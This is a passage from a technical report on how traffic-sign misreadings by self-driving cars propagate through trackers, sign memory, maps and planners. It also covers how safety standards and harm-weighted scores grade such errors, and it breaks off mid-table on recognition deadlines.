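Yield signs determine who goes first. In Lanelet2, a right-of-way rule lists the lanes that must yield and the lanes that have priority. Without such a rule, whichever vehicle reaches the crossing point first may go first by default. A car that misses a yield sign might therefore pull out because it expects to arrive first, while a driver on the main road expects it to wait.

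The effect of misreading a stop sign depends on what the car mistakes it for. If the car reads it as a yield sign, it should still check for traffic but may roll through without stopping. If the car reads it as a 60 km/h limit, it no longer plans to stop there and may also raise its target speed. Gao and colleagues give this second error their highest severity rating.

A self-driving car that detects a stop sign where there is none may brake unnecessarily. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a similar error in simulation, in which Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, braked for an obstacle that did not exist. The paper warns that an unnecessary stop on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision if the cars behind were too close. Drivers behind a car that braked for a nonexistent stop sign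 would face the same sudden stop.

### A no-entry or turn sign removes a route

Route-planning software represents the road network as a graph. Each junction is a node, and each direction of travel along a road between two junctions is an edge. The planner searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of edges to the destination.

*Navigational Rule Derivation* (Galaktionov, Luaces and Places, 2016) describes how to add signs to a road graph. A no-entry sign bans an edge, so no route can use it. A no-left-turn sign bans the move from one edge to another, but both roads stay open to cars coming from elsewhere. A sign that requires a right turn bans every other move at that junction. In Lanelet2, traffic rules similarly determine which lanes are passable and therefore which routes are possible, according to *lanelet2 routing* in the documentation for ROS, a widely used set of robotics software.

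The algorithm of Galaktionov and colleagues starts by treating every road as open in both directions, then removes whatever each sign forbids. If the software misses a no-entry sign, the forbidden direction stays in the road graph, and the planner will send the car the wrong way down a one-way street if the best route goes that way. If the software detects a no-entry sign that isn't there, it removes a legal road. This usually causes only a detour, but if that road is the only way to the destination, the planner finds no route and the car may be stuck. Reading "no left turn" as "no right turn" causes both errors, since it removes a legal turn and leaves the illegal one available.

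A sign can also be read correctly but applied to the wrong road. In the old town of Ávila in Spain, an algorithm for assigning signs to roads misplaced four of 35 one-way rules and one of 32 turn restrictions, even though other software had already located and identified the signs. The town's streets are simple, with at most one lane in each direction, so larger roads would probably be harder.

More recent models also have trouble assigning rules to lanes. Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning to Regulate*, trained a vision-language model to read signs and match each rule to the lanes it governs. One sign in their data reserves the innermost lane for buses between 17:00 and 19:00 on working days. The model extracted about 87% of the rules correctly, but only about 73% when it also had to match them to the right lanes. An earlier model extracted 89% correctly but scored 64% on the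 combined task. A planner using these results would sometimes close the wrong lane even when the model had read the sign correctly.

### When the planner has the right sign

The planner can also make mistakes after it receives a correct reading. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation. Their benchmark has 5,800 test scenes covering 34 signs in 29 types of scenario, with road layouts from maps of Moscow. They designed each scene so that obeying the sign requires a deliberate choice. For example, when a sign bans entry or a turn, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

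The team tested 17 planners. The eight standard ones succeeded in only 2.9 to 9.0% of cases. CaRL, which learned by trial and error with rewards for completing routes, scored lowest. Yet it reached its destination in 73.7% of scenes, more than any other standard planner, so a test that measured only arrivals would have ranked it first among the eight.

The standard planners' low scores suggest that a planner can learn to follow lanes and reach destinations without learning much about obeying signs. These planners had no explicit access to the traffic rules, so the scores are not evidence that they recognized the signs correctly and then failed to follow them.

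Another eight planners were versions of the standard ones with added constraints for each sign, such as braking hard before a stop line. These succeeded in 64.3 to 80.0% of cases. The team then trained PlanT-2, one of the standard planners, on successful drives by these versions and gave it the type and value of each sign as inputs. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. It handled speed limits (96.2%) and obstacles or closed lanes (90.8%) better than right of way (57.2%) and routing (58.4%).

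In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but did not reach the destination. This happened in 24.7% of scenes, while it broke the sign's rule in only 3.4%. It obeyed one routing sign every time but succeeded in just 36% of those scenes, mostly because it crashed or left the road. A vehicle can therefore read a sign correctly and still act wrongly, as Waymo's explanation for its school-bus violations also suggests.

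Planning faults can also affect software intended for real vehicles. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched for faults in Apollo's planner and found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 simulated tests. The researchers traced these behaviours to 15 causes and patched four of them, which eliminated the related problems. Because the method searches for situations that cause trouble, these numbers do not give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

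### When the planner loses the sign

Smirnova and colleagues also tested how much the trained planner depended on the signs. They ran it twice on 580 scenes, once with the usual sign data and once with each sign still included as an object but its type removed.

| Type of sign | Complied, with sign identity | Complied, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right of way | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 98.8% | 18.8% |
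| Obstacles and closed lanes | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Routing | 98.2% | 50.9% |
| All | 90.3% | 28.9% |

The large drop for speed signs makes sense, since a planner cannot infer from the shape of a road whether the limit is 30 or 50. Routing compliance fell only to about half, possibly because a planner choosing between a legal and an illegal road will sometimes pick the legal one by chance. Some cars may also have crashed before they could break the rule.

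At crosswalks, compliance stayed at 100% without the sign, because the planner could still respond to the road markings and pedestrians. That figure overstates the planner's reliability, since it comes from only 20 scenes and crosswalk compliance across the full test was about 81%. The comparison still illustrates that some rules depend on the sign more than others. A car that misses a crosswalk sign may yield anyway because it detects a pedestrian, but one that misses a speed limit may have no other cue unless the map supplies one.

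The benchmark gives the planner each sign's type and value directly, so it does not test recognition errors. Removing a sign's identity is similar to missing the sign for the whole approach, but the team did not test phantom signs or misclassified signs.

By a rough estimate, missed signs would reduce this planner's compliance far less than its own planning errors do. Lazar and colleagues' recognition pipeline failed to detect 0.49% of signs. If every miss reduced compliance as much as removing the sign's identity did, misses at that rate would lower compliance by only 0.3 percentage points. Even with perfect sign data, the planner failed to comply in 9.7% of the 580 scenes and 3.4% of the full test. Those two figures differ by more than chance would likely produce, so the team may have counted compliance differently, but both are much larger than 0.3 points. The estimate leaves out misclassified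 signs, which could do more harm per error than misses because the planner would be following a false instruction.

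## Why many recognition errors never reach the brakes

At 50 km/h a car covers the last 50 m before a stop sign in 3.6 seconds. A camera that takes 20 frames per second gives the software about 70 chances to find the sign in that time. The car needs only one confirmed reading before the point where it must start braking. After that, the detector can miss the sign in many frames without affecting the brakes, since trackers, sign memory and maps preserve the information, though each works only under certain conditions.

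### How a tracker bridges the gaps

A tracker creates a record of a sign, called a track, once the detector has found the sign in several frames in a row. It deletes the track only after a longer run of misses. The simulations in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) required four detections to create a track and 40 consecutive misses to delete it, a setting taken from the research literature. At 20 frames per second, that is 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds. Some trackers delete tracks much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Baidu's Apollo does so after six misses and Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, after five.

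The limit on consecutive missed frames matters a great deal. If a detector misses a sign in half of all frames, and misses are independent between frames, the chance that it misses the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. For 40 frames, the chance is about one in a trillion. If the detector misses the sign in 90% of frames, the chances rise to 53% for six frames and 1.5% for 40.

Creating the track is harder. At a 90% miss rate, the chance of detecting the sign in all of four given consecutive frames is only 1 in 10,000. A tracker therefore needs at least one short run of good frames before the car reaches its braking point.

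### The stop-sign test of 2023

Security researchers had shown for years that altered stop signs could defeat detectors, but they usually counted only the frames in which the detector failed. Of the camera-based object detection studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed, only 7.4% tested how the whole vehicle behaved.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues filmed altered signs beside a real road at distances of 4 to 45 m and measured how often four detectors found them. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard speed controller.

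The detectors failed on the altered signs in up to 71.2% of measurements. Yet the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs for each combination, because it was tracking the sign before it reached its braking point.

The 71.2% overstates what the alteration did. It is an average over nine distance bands for YOLOv2, an old detector that could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. By the same average, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time. The results for YOLOv5, a newer detector, give a clearer comparison:

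| Distance to sign | Frames with unaltered sign found | Frames with altered sign found |
|---|---|---|
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% |

In this simulation, the car needed about 20 m to stop from 35 mph. Just before the car got that close to the altered sign, YOLOv5 still detected the sign in most frames, which was enough to create a track. Nearly all of the misses happened further away, where the car did not yet need to respond to the sign.

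With only ten runs per combination, a car that crossed the line 26% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of never crossing it. A later comparison in the same paper includes only the combinations of speed and detector where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, which excludes three. The zeros are therefore most convincing for detectors with enough range.

The outcome also depended on how hard the car could brake. The team retested YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. At 6.0 m/s² the car never crossed the line, but at a gentler 3.4 m/s² it crossed in 20 to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. Stopping at the gentler rate takes 36 m, a distance at which the detector never found the altered sign and found the unaltered one in only a quarter of frames. The car most likely crossed the line because the tracker had no detected sign to follow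 when braking should have started.

Disturbances that the team designed with the whole vehicle in mind did cause violations, in about 70% of runs on average.

### A failure at low speed

Shen and colleagues tested three kinds of altered stop sign in PASS, a simulation platform they built, at speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in varying light and weather. Two never caused a violation. The detector failed to recognize the third in more than 90% of frames within 10 m of the sign, but the car crossed the stop line only at 10 mph, the lowest speed tested.

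The slower car spent more consecutive frames close to the sign, so the tracker had time to reach its limit of 40 misses and delete the track. The slower car also started braking closer to the sign, because at 3.4 m/s² it needs only about 3 m to stop from 10 mph, compared with 26 m from 30 mph. At 30 mph, the car had begun to brake long before it came within 10 m of the sign. When the researchers also let the software take the stop sign from a map, the car stopped even at 10 mph.

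### What later studies found about other objects

More recent studies of missed detections have mostly examined vehicles and obstacles. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how much braking, swerving or needless slowing each error would cause in two public driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds the team chose for a critical error. That agrees with the stop-sign results, although the share depends on the thresholds. The team does not offer its measures as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to its own errors.

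Short gaps in detection can still be dangerous when the object is close and moving. In the motorway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the software lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. *ADPerf* (2025) describes a tracker that deletes an obstacle after it goes undetected for more than one second. When the obstacle reappears, it has no history, so its predicted path is unreliable, and the car can freeze while it keeps replanning.

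Losing the tracking history of a sign matters less than losing that of a moving object, because the sign stays in place. But if the tracker deletes a sign, the detector has to find it again and the new reading has to pass the confirmation rule, when the vehicle is closer to the sign.

### Sign memory in production cars

A speed limit stays in force long after the sign has left the camera's view, so a car that follows limits must store the limit for longer than it tracks the sign. Smirnova and colleagues, for example, trained a planner with a dedicated slot for the type and value of the sign currently in force.

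Some production cars also keep a sign in memory after it is out of view, if they have not yet passed it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the sign's position. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory in every trial, even after 60 seconds. They cleared a stop sign from the display, or switched to a new speed limit, only when they passed that position. The fourth model had lost the sign after 20 seconds.

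This kind of memory is useful when a lorry blocks a sign that the car has already read, but it also means the car will respond to a sign that a road crew has just taken away. The trials used signs that the cars had read correctly, so they don't show whether a later, better reading would replace an early mistake.

The same team drove the four models past altered stop and speed limit signs, in 30 combinations of car and sign. The car still recognised the sign in 28 of them. The researchers suggest that memory may be a major reason, because a car that recognises a sign once during the approach can store it.

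The test results suggest that sign memory is not the only reason. Both successful alterations worked in all three runs on a vehicle model that has sign memory. The one model without it recognised every altered sign it met, so its detector must have coped with the alterations unaided, and the other detectors may have done so too. The tests also took place at 5 mph, for safety. The last 50 m take 22 seconds at that speed and 3.7 seconds at 30 mph, so the software had about six times as many chances to store the sign as it would at 30 mph.

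### Why memory hides misses but keeps phantom signs

In an idealised model, the car's memory stores a sign after a single detection, and each approach lasts 30 independent frames. If the detector reports a sign with probability *q* in each frame, the chance that it reports nothing in all 30 is (1 − *q*)³⁰. This is the chance of missing a real sign completely or, if the sign is a phantom, of avoiding the error.

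| Share of frames with a report | If the sign is real, chance of missing it entirely | If there is no sign, chance of storing a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 26% |
| 5% | 21% | 79% |
| 10% | 4% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With this memory, a car whose detector sees a real sign in only 10% of frames misses the sign entirely just 4% of the time. But a phantom rate of 1% per frame produces a phantom sign in 26% of such stretches, and at 20 frames per second it would mean a false detection about every five seconds. A real system needs a far lower phantom rate, or a confirmation rule that requires several detections.

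Wang and colleagues prove a more general version. They divide the approach into segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. The car misses a real sign only if the detector fails in every segment, so the chance of a miss is the product of the failure rates. It stores a phantom if the detector is fooled in even one segment. If the two kinds of error are equally likely within each segment, the car is always at least as likely to store a phantom as to miss a real sign. With five segments and a 50% error rate in each, it would miss 3.1% of real signs and store 96.9% of phantoms.

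A false stop-sign detection has to occur early enough to change the car's plan. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used PASS to simulate a car approaching objects that detectors could mistake for stop signs. The car stopped in all ten runs with an object that was misidentified from far away. It never stopped for three other objects that were misidentified only at close range, in ten runs each. The researchers conclude that these later detections left too little time to affect the car's decision. However, the object misidentified from far away was also misidentified in more frames, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distance from that of persistence.

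### Maps and other sensors as a second source

A map can supply a sign that the camera misses. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the two sources. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera misses one stop sign in 100, the map lacks two in 100, and these errors are independent. A car that stops when either source contains a sign will miss only one in 5,000. A car that stops only when both agree will miss almost three in 100, but it will ignore most signs that aren't really there. Each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

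Tesla's manual for its older stop-sign function warns that even the latest map data omits some stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras. Where its road ends at a T-junction, the car can plan a stop from the map alone, but it may drive on if the map lacks the junction and there is no sign or stop line.

Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser pulses, are of little use for reading a printed number. But if the car misses a stop sign, they can detect a lorry crossing the junction, and the car may then brake in time. It would avoid the collision but would still have run the stop sign. Braking in time also depends on the lorry being visible early enough, whereas a car that recognises the stop sign slows down before anything appears.

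### Where the safeguards run out

Trackers and memory can only preserve a reading that the car has already made. Suppose a parked van hides a stop sign until a car travelling at 50 km/h is 20 m from the line. Reading the sign over four frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car covers 2.8 m. To stop in the remaining 17.2 m, it has to brake at 5.6 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. If the van hid the sign until the last 12 m, the car would need to brake at 10.5 m/s², which is more than its tyres can provide, so only a map that already contains the sign would help.

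At temporary roadworks, a car often cannot rely on its map to make up for a missed sign. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after incidents in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's account of six events in Phoenix that April, in which cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". The roadworks were planned in advance, so information about them existed before the cars arrived, but it evidently did not keep them out.

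Recognition may not have been the only fault, because the software could also give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The problem continued after the first recall. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

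An outdated map can do more harm than a missing one. If a city lowers a limit from 50 to 30 km/h and the map still lists 50, a car that gives priority to the map will discard a correct camera reading. This is one possible explanation for the screens in Brussels that showed 30 and then 50. A car that gives priority to the camera avoids that error, but if the camera misses the new sign, the car will use the old limit from the map without warning. When the two sources disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong, but not which one.

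These safeguards are least effective against errors that all frames share. The calculations above treat each frame as independent, as did the 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues, which dropped detections at random within each distance band. On the road, low sun, fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar sign design can impair recognition in every frame as the vehicle approaches a sign.

Suppose again that a detector finds real signs in 10% of the frames that show them. If each frame is an independent chance to find the sign, the car misses 4% of signs. But the detector would have the same per-frame score if it found one sign in ten in every frame and never found the other nine, and the car would then miss 90%.

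When errors repeat across frames, the car stores fewer phantom signs, but each one is harder to remove. If the detector mistakes one roadside object in 100 for a sign in every frame, the car stores a phantom for 1% of objects, rather than the 26% it would store if errors were independent between frames. But those phantoms will pass any confirmation rule, and the car may detect them early enough to brake. The "80" sticker on the back of a lorry is a common example.

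Cars in a fleet that runs the same software can also share errors. If one car fails to recognise a closure sign, the next car to reach it may fail too. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on the same day, 19 April.

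## How much harm each kind of error can do

Some errors that affect braking or acceleration are far more dangerous than others, but a model's overall accuracy counts them all equally. Suppose two models each read 98% of speed limit signs correctly. The first model's errors are all 50 km/h signs read as 60, while the second's are all 30 km/h signs read as 50. The second model's errors make cars drive down residential streets at 20 km/h over the limit.

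### What the extra speed costs

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's Power Model, which relates traffic speed to crashes, gives a rough idea of the difference. In this model, the number of fatal crashes changes with the fourth power of average speed. If the average speed on a road rises from 50 to 60 km/h, fatal crashes increase by a factor of (60/50)⁴, or about 2.1. A rise from 30 to 50 km/h increases them by a factor of (50/30)⁴, or about 7.7.

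These factors apply when all the traffic on a road speeds up, but a misread sign speeds up one car. The original data came from rural Swedish roads where speed limits changed between 1967 and 1972, according to *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma*.

Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) later revised the model in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*. They combined studies published after 2000 and estimated an exponent of 5.5 for the number of deaths. Deaths rise faster than fatal crashes because a faster crash can kill more people. They also fitted an exponential model, in which each additional km/h multiplies deaths by the same factor, about 1.08.

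| Formula | 50 → 60 km/h | 30 → 50 km/h | Added risk, second step relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Model, exponent 4 (fatal crashes) | × 2.1 | × 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Power Model, exponent 5.5 (deaths) | × 2.7 | × 16.6 | 9.0 |
| Exponential model (deaths) | × 2.2 | × 5.0 | 3.2 |

Under all three formulas, the second model's errors are worse, by a factor of three to nine if both streets start with the same risk. The factors differ because the Power Model uses the proportional change in speed and the exponential model uses the difference in km/h. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, considers the exponential model the better description. Elvik and colleagues found that both models fitted very well, but their data on deaths covered only speeds of about 55 km/h and above, so every figure for the step from 30 to 50 km/h is an extrapolation. They also reanalysed three Australian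 studies of individual drivers and found a relationship of the same shape, perhaps slightly weaker, which gives some support for applying the formulas to a single car.

The formulas don't apply to errors that slow only one car. The Power Model predicts 87% fewer fatal crashes when speed drops from 50 to 30 km/h, but it assumes that all traffic slows down together, and a car that brakes alone can cause a rear-end collision.

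### Severity, exposure and controllability

Crash formulas cover only speed. Carmakers grade hazards of every kind using ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Engineers list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone and rate each of these hazardous events on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, where drivers can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where an average driver would find that difficult or impossible.

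The sum of the three ratings determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system. It does not depend on how often the software makes the error, because the exposure rating covers only how often situations arise in which the error would matter.

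The ratings below are illustrative:

| Error | Severity | Exposure | Attentive driver | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign, with another vehicle crossing | S3 | E3 | C2: level B | C3: level C |
| 30 read as 80, with pedestrians nearby | S3 | E4 | C1: level B | C3: level D |

Either error can kill, so both rate S3. The misread limit rates higher for exposure because a car in town passes pedestrians on almost every trip, but less often reaches a stop sign just as another vehicle is crossing. A driver can feel the car accelerating after it misreads the limit and can brake, so that error rates C1. A missed stop sign is harder to notice, so it rates C2. Without a driver, the misread limit rises by two levels and the stop sign by one, because the misread limit's rating relied more on the driver. Another engineer might reasonably give the stop sign E4, which would raise it by one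 level in both columns.

*SaSeVAL* (2021) rates a car that misses a roadworks warning during automated driving as S3, E3 and C3, or level C, because the driver is not supposed to be watching the road. This matches the rating for a similar hazard, a missed stop sign in a driverless car. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 industrial ratings of unintended drive force, which has much the same effect as accelerating for a misread speed limit. The highest of these ratings is level C, one level below the illustrative rating for a misread limit in a driverless car.

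The ratings depend on judgement. In the same project, two engineers first trained together on the definitions and then both reviewed every case. They still disagreed on about 10% of the annotations, which a senior colleague settled. Nine language models did much worse at rating the cases, and controllability was the hardest of the three scales for them.

Strictly speaking, ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, but a recognition model can misread a sign when nothing has broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers errors of this kind. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 21448 recommends the same three scales as ISO 26262.

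### Taking credit for a driver who may not be there

In *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object to applying these ratings to driverless cars. The analysis of a conventional car assumes that a competent driver will react to malfunctions, which generally lowers the integrity requirements for the car's components. If nobody is driving, the automation has to do everything the driver was assumed to do, such as pressing the brake harder when power assistance fails. The engineers who build the automation may not know what those assumptions were, because another company may hold the analysis.

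The same problem could arise if a supplier develops a sign-reading camera to level B for cars with attentive drivers and a robotaxi company then buys it. By the ratings above, the camera would be two levels short of what the misread limit requires.

Even with someone in the driver's seat, the assumption that a person will correct the car's error can fail. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, argues that it is hard to make sure a human supervisor can intervene effectively, and that drivers may stop paying attention if they think the car can do more than it can. In the Brussels test, Tesla's screen often showed the driver the wrong limit too, so a controllability rating of C1 would have been too generous.

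In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the driver's contribution with two properties that engineers can measure. "Transferability" is the car's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do.

Transferability would help little with a misread sign, because the backup takes over only after the car detects a problem, and a car that reads a 30 as an 80 with high confidence doesn't detect one. Predictability is more relevant, because drivers on the main road expect a car at a stop sign to stop, and some will brake if they see that it isn't slowing down. But a developer who counts on this is relying on other drivers to correct the car's errors.

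### Scoring each confusion by its harm

An integrity level applies to a whole hazard, such as running a stop sign, so engineers comparing two recognition models need a more detailed table that gives a weight to each possible confusion. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposed such a table for objects on the road. It gives the heaviest penalty to mistaking a pedestrian for empty background, and one of the lightest to mistaking empty background for a pedestrian.

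In 2025, Gao and colleagues built such a table for traffic signs. They began with a failure-mode table, a standard engineering tool that lists how a system can fail, why, and with what effect. It has eight entries:

- a wrong class
- no output
- slow processing
- hardware failure
- a security breach
- deliberately altered input
- missing input, for example from a blocked camera
- a late wake-up signal

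Their scoring covers only the first. A system could therefore miss many signs, or read them too late, without losing any points.

For each pair of signs, the team rated the harm of confusing them as none (level 0), minor (level 1) or severe, meaning it could cause a serious accident (level 2). These levels carry penalties of 0, 1 and 10. The risk score is the average penalty per test image, and the safety score is 1 / (1 + risk). A model with 17 severe and 27 minor errors in 6,315 images has a risk score of (17 × 10 + 27) / 6,315 = 0.031 and a safety score of 0.970.

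The researchers used this score to combine three image-recognition networks, an approach known as N-version machine learning. Each network gives a probability for every sign. In weighted soft voting, the system multiplies each network's probabilities by that network's weight, adds up the results for each sign and chooses the sign with the highest total. The researchers gave larger weights to networks with lower risk scores. They set the weights using half of the 12,630 test images in the German benchmark and tested the result on the other half. For comparison, they asked the language model GPT-4o to choose weights.

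| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Simple majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote, weights from risk scores | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |
| Soft vote, weights from GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 |

The vote with GPT-4o's weights was the most accurate system, with about 95 errors, compared with 101 for the vote with risk-based weights. But it was not the safest, because 55 of its errors were minor or severe, compared with 35 for the vote with risk-based weights.

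The benefit of voting is less certain because there were few severe errors. When the team divided the German test images differently, weighted soft voting reduced severe errors only from 16 to 14. On ArTS, a set of Arabic traffic signs, two of the three networks made no severe errors on unaltered images, so voting could not improve on them.

The penalties for misreading speed limits are roughly in line with the crash formulas. Reading a 30 as a 50 counts as severe and carries ten times the penalty of reading a 50 as a 60, which counts as minor. That ratio is slightly above the range of three to nine in the earlier table. Other ratings are harder to defend. The study rates reading a stop sign as "danger" or "go right" as harmless, but a car that made either error might not stop.

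### Signs that demand the same behaviour

Another approach starts from what the law requires the car to do. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, went through Germany's road traffic regulations and listed how a driver must behave around each kind of object. They merged kinds that require exactly the same behaviour, since a car doesn't need to tell them apart to obey the law. Trees and walls, for example, can share a category.

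This produced 39 legal categories, which the team arranged in a tree where each branch adds requirements. If a category could go in more than one place, they placed it according to the requirement with the most severe penalty in the German catalogue of traffic penalties. They then split some categories further by how likely or harmful a collision would be.

A developer can set a looser limit on confusions between signs in the same legal category, because these don't change what the car must do. Developers can seldom do the same for confusions between categories. Mori and colleagues found that most of these lead directly to breaking a rule, and identified only two cases where the mistake would be acceptable because it made the car more cautious.

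The study leaves out the different types of traffic sign, but its method can be extended to them. Warnings of a bend and of an uneven road both call for caution, so confusing them would usually matter little. Each speed limit, however, needs its own category. Stop and yield signs both require the car to give way, but a stop sign also requires it to halt. A car that reads a yield sign as a stop sign therefore still does everything the yield sign requires, while a car that makes the opposite error omits the halt. Similarly, a car that reads a speed limit of 50 as 30 can stay within the law, unlike one that reads 30 as 50. The limits on recognition error therefore depend on which sign is mistaken for which, although needless braking is also risky.

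Software can also consider what each sign requires a car to do when it chooses between possible readings. Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, assigned an action to each of ten German signs and a cost in euros to each way of mistaking one sign for another. Their method selects the sign with the lowest average cost in the worst 10% of outcomes, which may not be the most probable sign. When the image was poor, it often chose the roadworks sign, because the action for that sign is to go slowly and carefully. On noisy or low-resolution images, the method chose the right action nearly 20% more often than picking the most probable sign did. The tests used cropped images, so they did not measure how a car would behave.

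### An empty junction and a busy one

These tables give each confusion a single weight, but the harm also depends on where it happens. Missing a stop sign is illegal but harmless at an empty junction, and can be fatal at a busy one.

Suppose a car misses one stop sign in 10,000. At a quiet rural junction where another vehicle is in the way on one approach in 200, the car runs the sign and enters that vehicle's path once in two million approaches. At a busy junction where a vehicle is in the way on one approach in four, this happens once in 40,000 approaches, or 50 times as often.

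That calculation assumes that the car is equally likely to miss either sign. Heavy traffic may make misses more common, for example because lorries hide the sign. If the car misses one sign in 2,000 when another vehicle is crossing at the busy junction, the dangerous event happens once in 8,000 approaches. A miss rate averaged over all junctions would conceal this. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes how to avoid this problem by limiting the probability of the hazardous behaviour under the conditions that make it dangerous. For a stop sign, the developer would set a maximum miss rate for approaches with crossing traffic and test the car on those approaches.

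A car that misses a sign can still brake for traffic it detects, so a single miss might be more dangerous at a quiet junction than at a busy one if a hedge hides a fast car until the last moment.

A harm-weighted score averages over situations, so many harmless misses at empty junctions can lower the weight given to misses at busy ones. ISO 26262 is stricter because engineers rate each situation as a separate hazardous event, and Schildbach explains that a requirement takes the highest safety integrity level of all the safety goals it serves. If the busy junction needs level D, the requirement to recognise stop signs is level D everywhere. This is sensible for stop signs because the software has to read the sign before it can determine whether the junction is empty.

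### Who should set the weights

Gao and colleagues chose their own penalties, and a small change to them can alter the ranking. On the second division of the German images, one voting method made 16 severe and 25 minor errors, and another made 14 severe and 46 minor errors. With a penalty of 10 for a severe error and 1 for a minor error, the first method is slightly safer (185 points against 186), but the second is safer if the severe penalty is above 10.5. A developer who set the penalty after seeing the results could therefore decide which method ranked as safer.

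Liu and colleagues call their costs "user-specific" and base them on estimates of what traffic violations cost, including fines and vehicle damage. Letting users set the costs is hard to justify on public roads, where much of the harm falls on pedestrians and people in other cars. Penalty catalogues have more democratic authority, but fines measure injury imperfectly because they also reflect how blameworthy an offence is and what will deter drivers. Crash data measure injury more directly, but the speed formulas don't cover stop signs or turn restrictions.

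A public authority should probably use crash data, where they exist, to set the weights, or at least a permitted range, before developers test their models. Developers would then report the number of errors at each severity level as well as the combined score, so that others could apply different weights. Sometimes the choice of weights will not change which method ranks first. In the first German test, the soft vote with risk-based weights made the fewest severe errors and the fewest minor ones, so it would rank first with any positive penalties, provided that people accept which confusions count as severe.

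## How late a sign may be recognised

A correct reading does not help if it comes too late for the car to brake. How late it may come depends on how far away the camera can first read the sign, how fast the car is travelling and how hard the car will brake.

### Deriving the deadline

Take a stop sign that stands at its stop line. Let R be the distance at which the sign becomes readable, v the car's speed and a its planned deceleration. Braking to a halt takes a distance of v²/2a, so the car can travel R − v²/2a before it has to start slowing down. It covers that distance at speed v. The total delay, from the moment the sign becomes readable to the moment the brakes take effect, must therefore not exceed

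(R − v²/2a) / v

With R = 60 m and a = 3 m/s², a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 32 m to brake to a stop. It covers the other 28 m in 2.0 seconds, which is the time available to recognise the sign.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time available for all delays |
|---|---|---|
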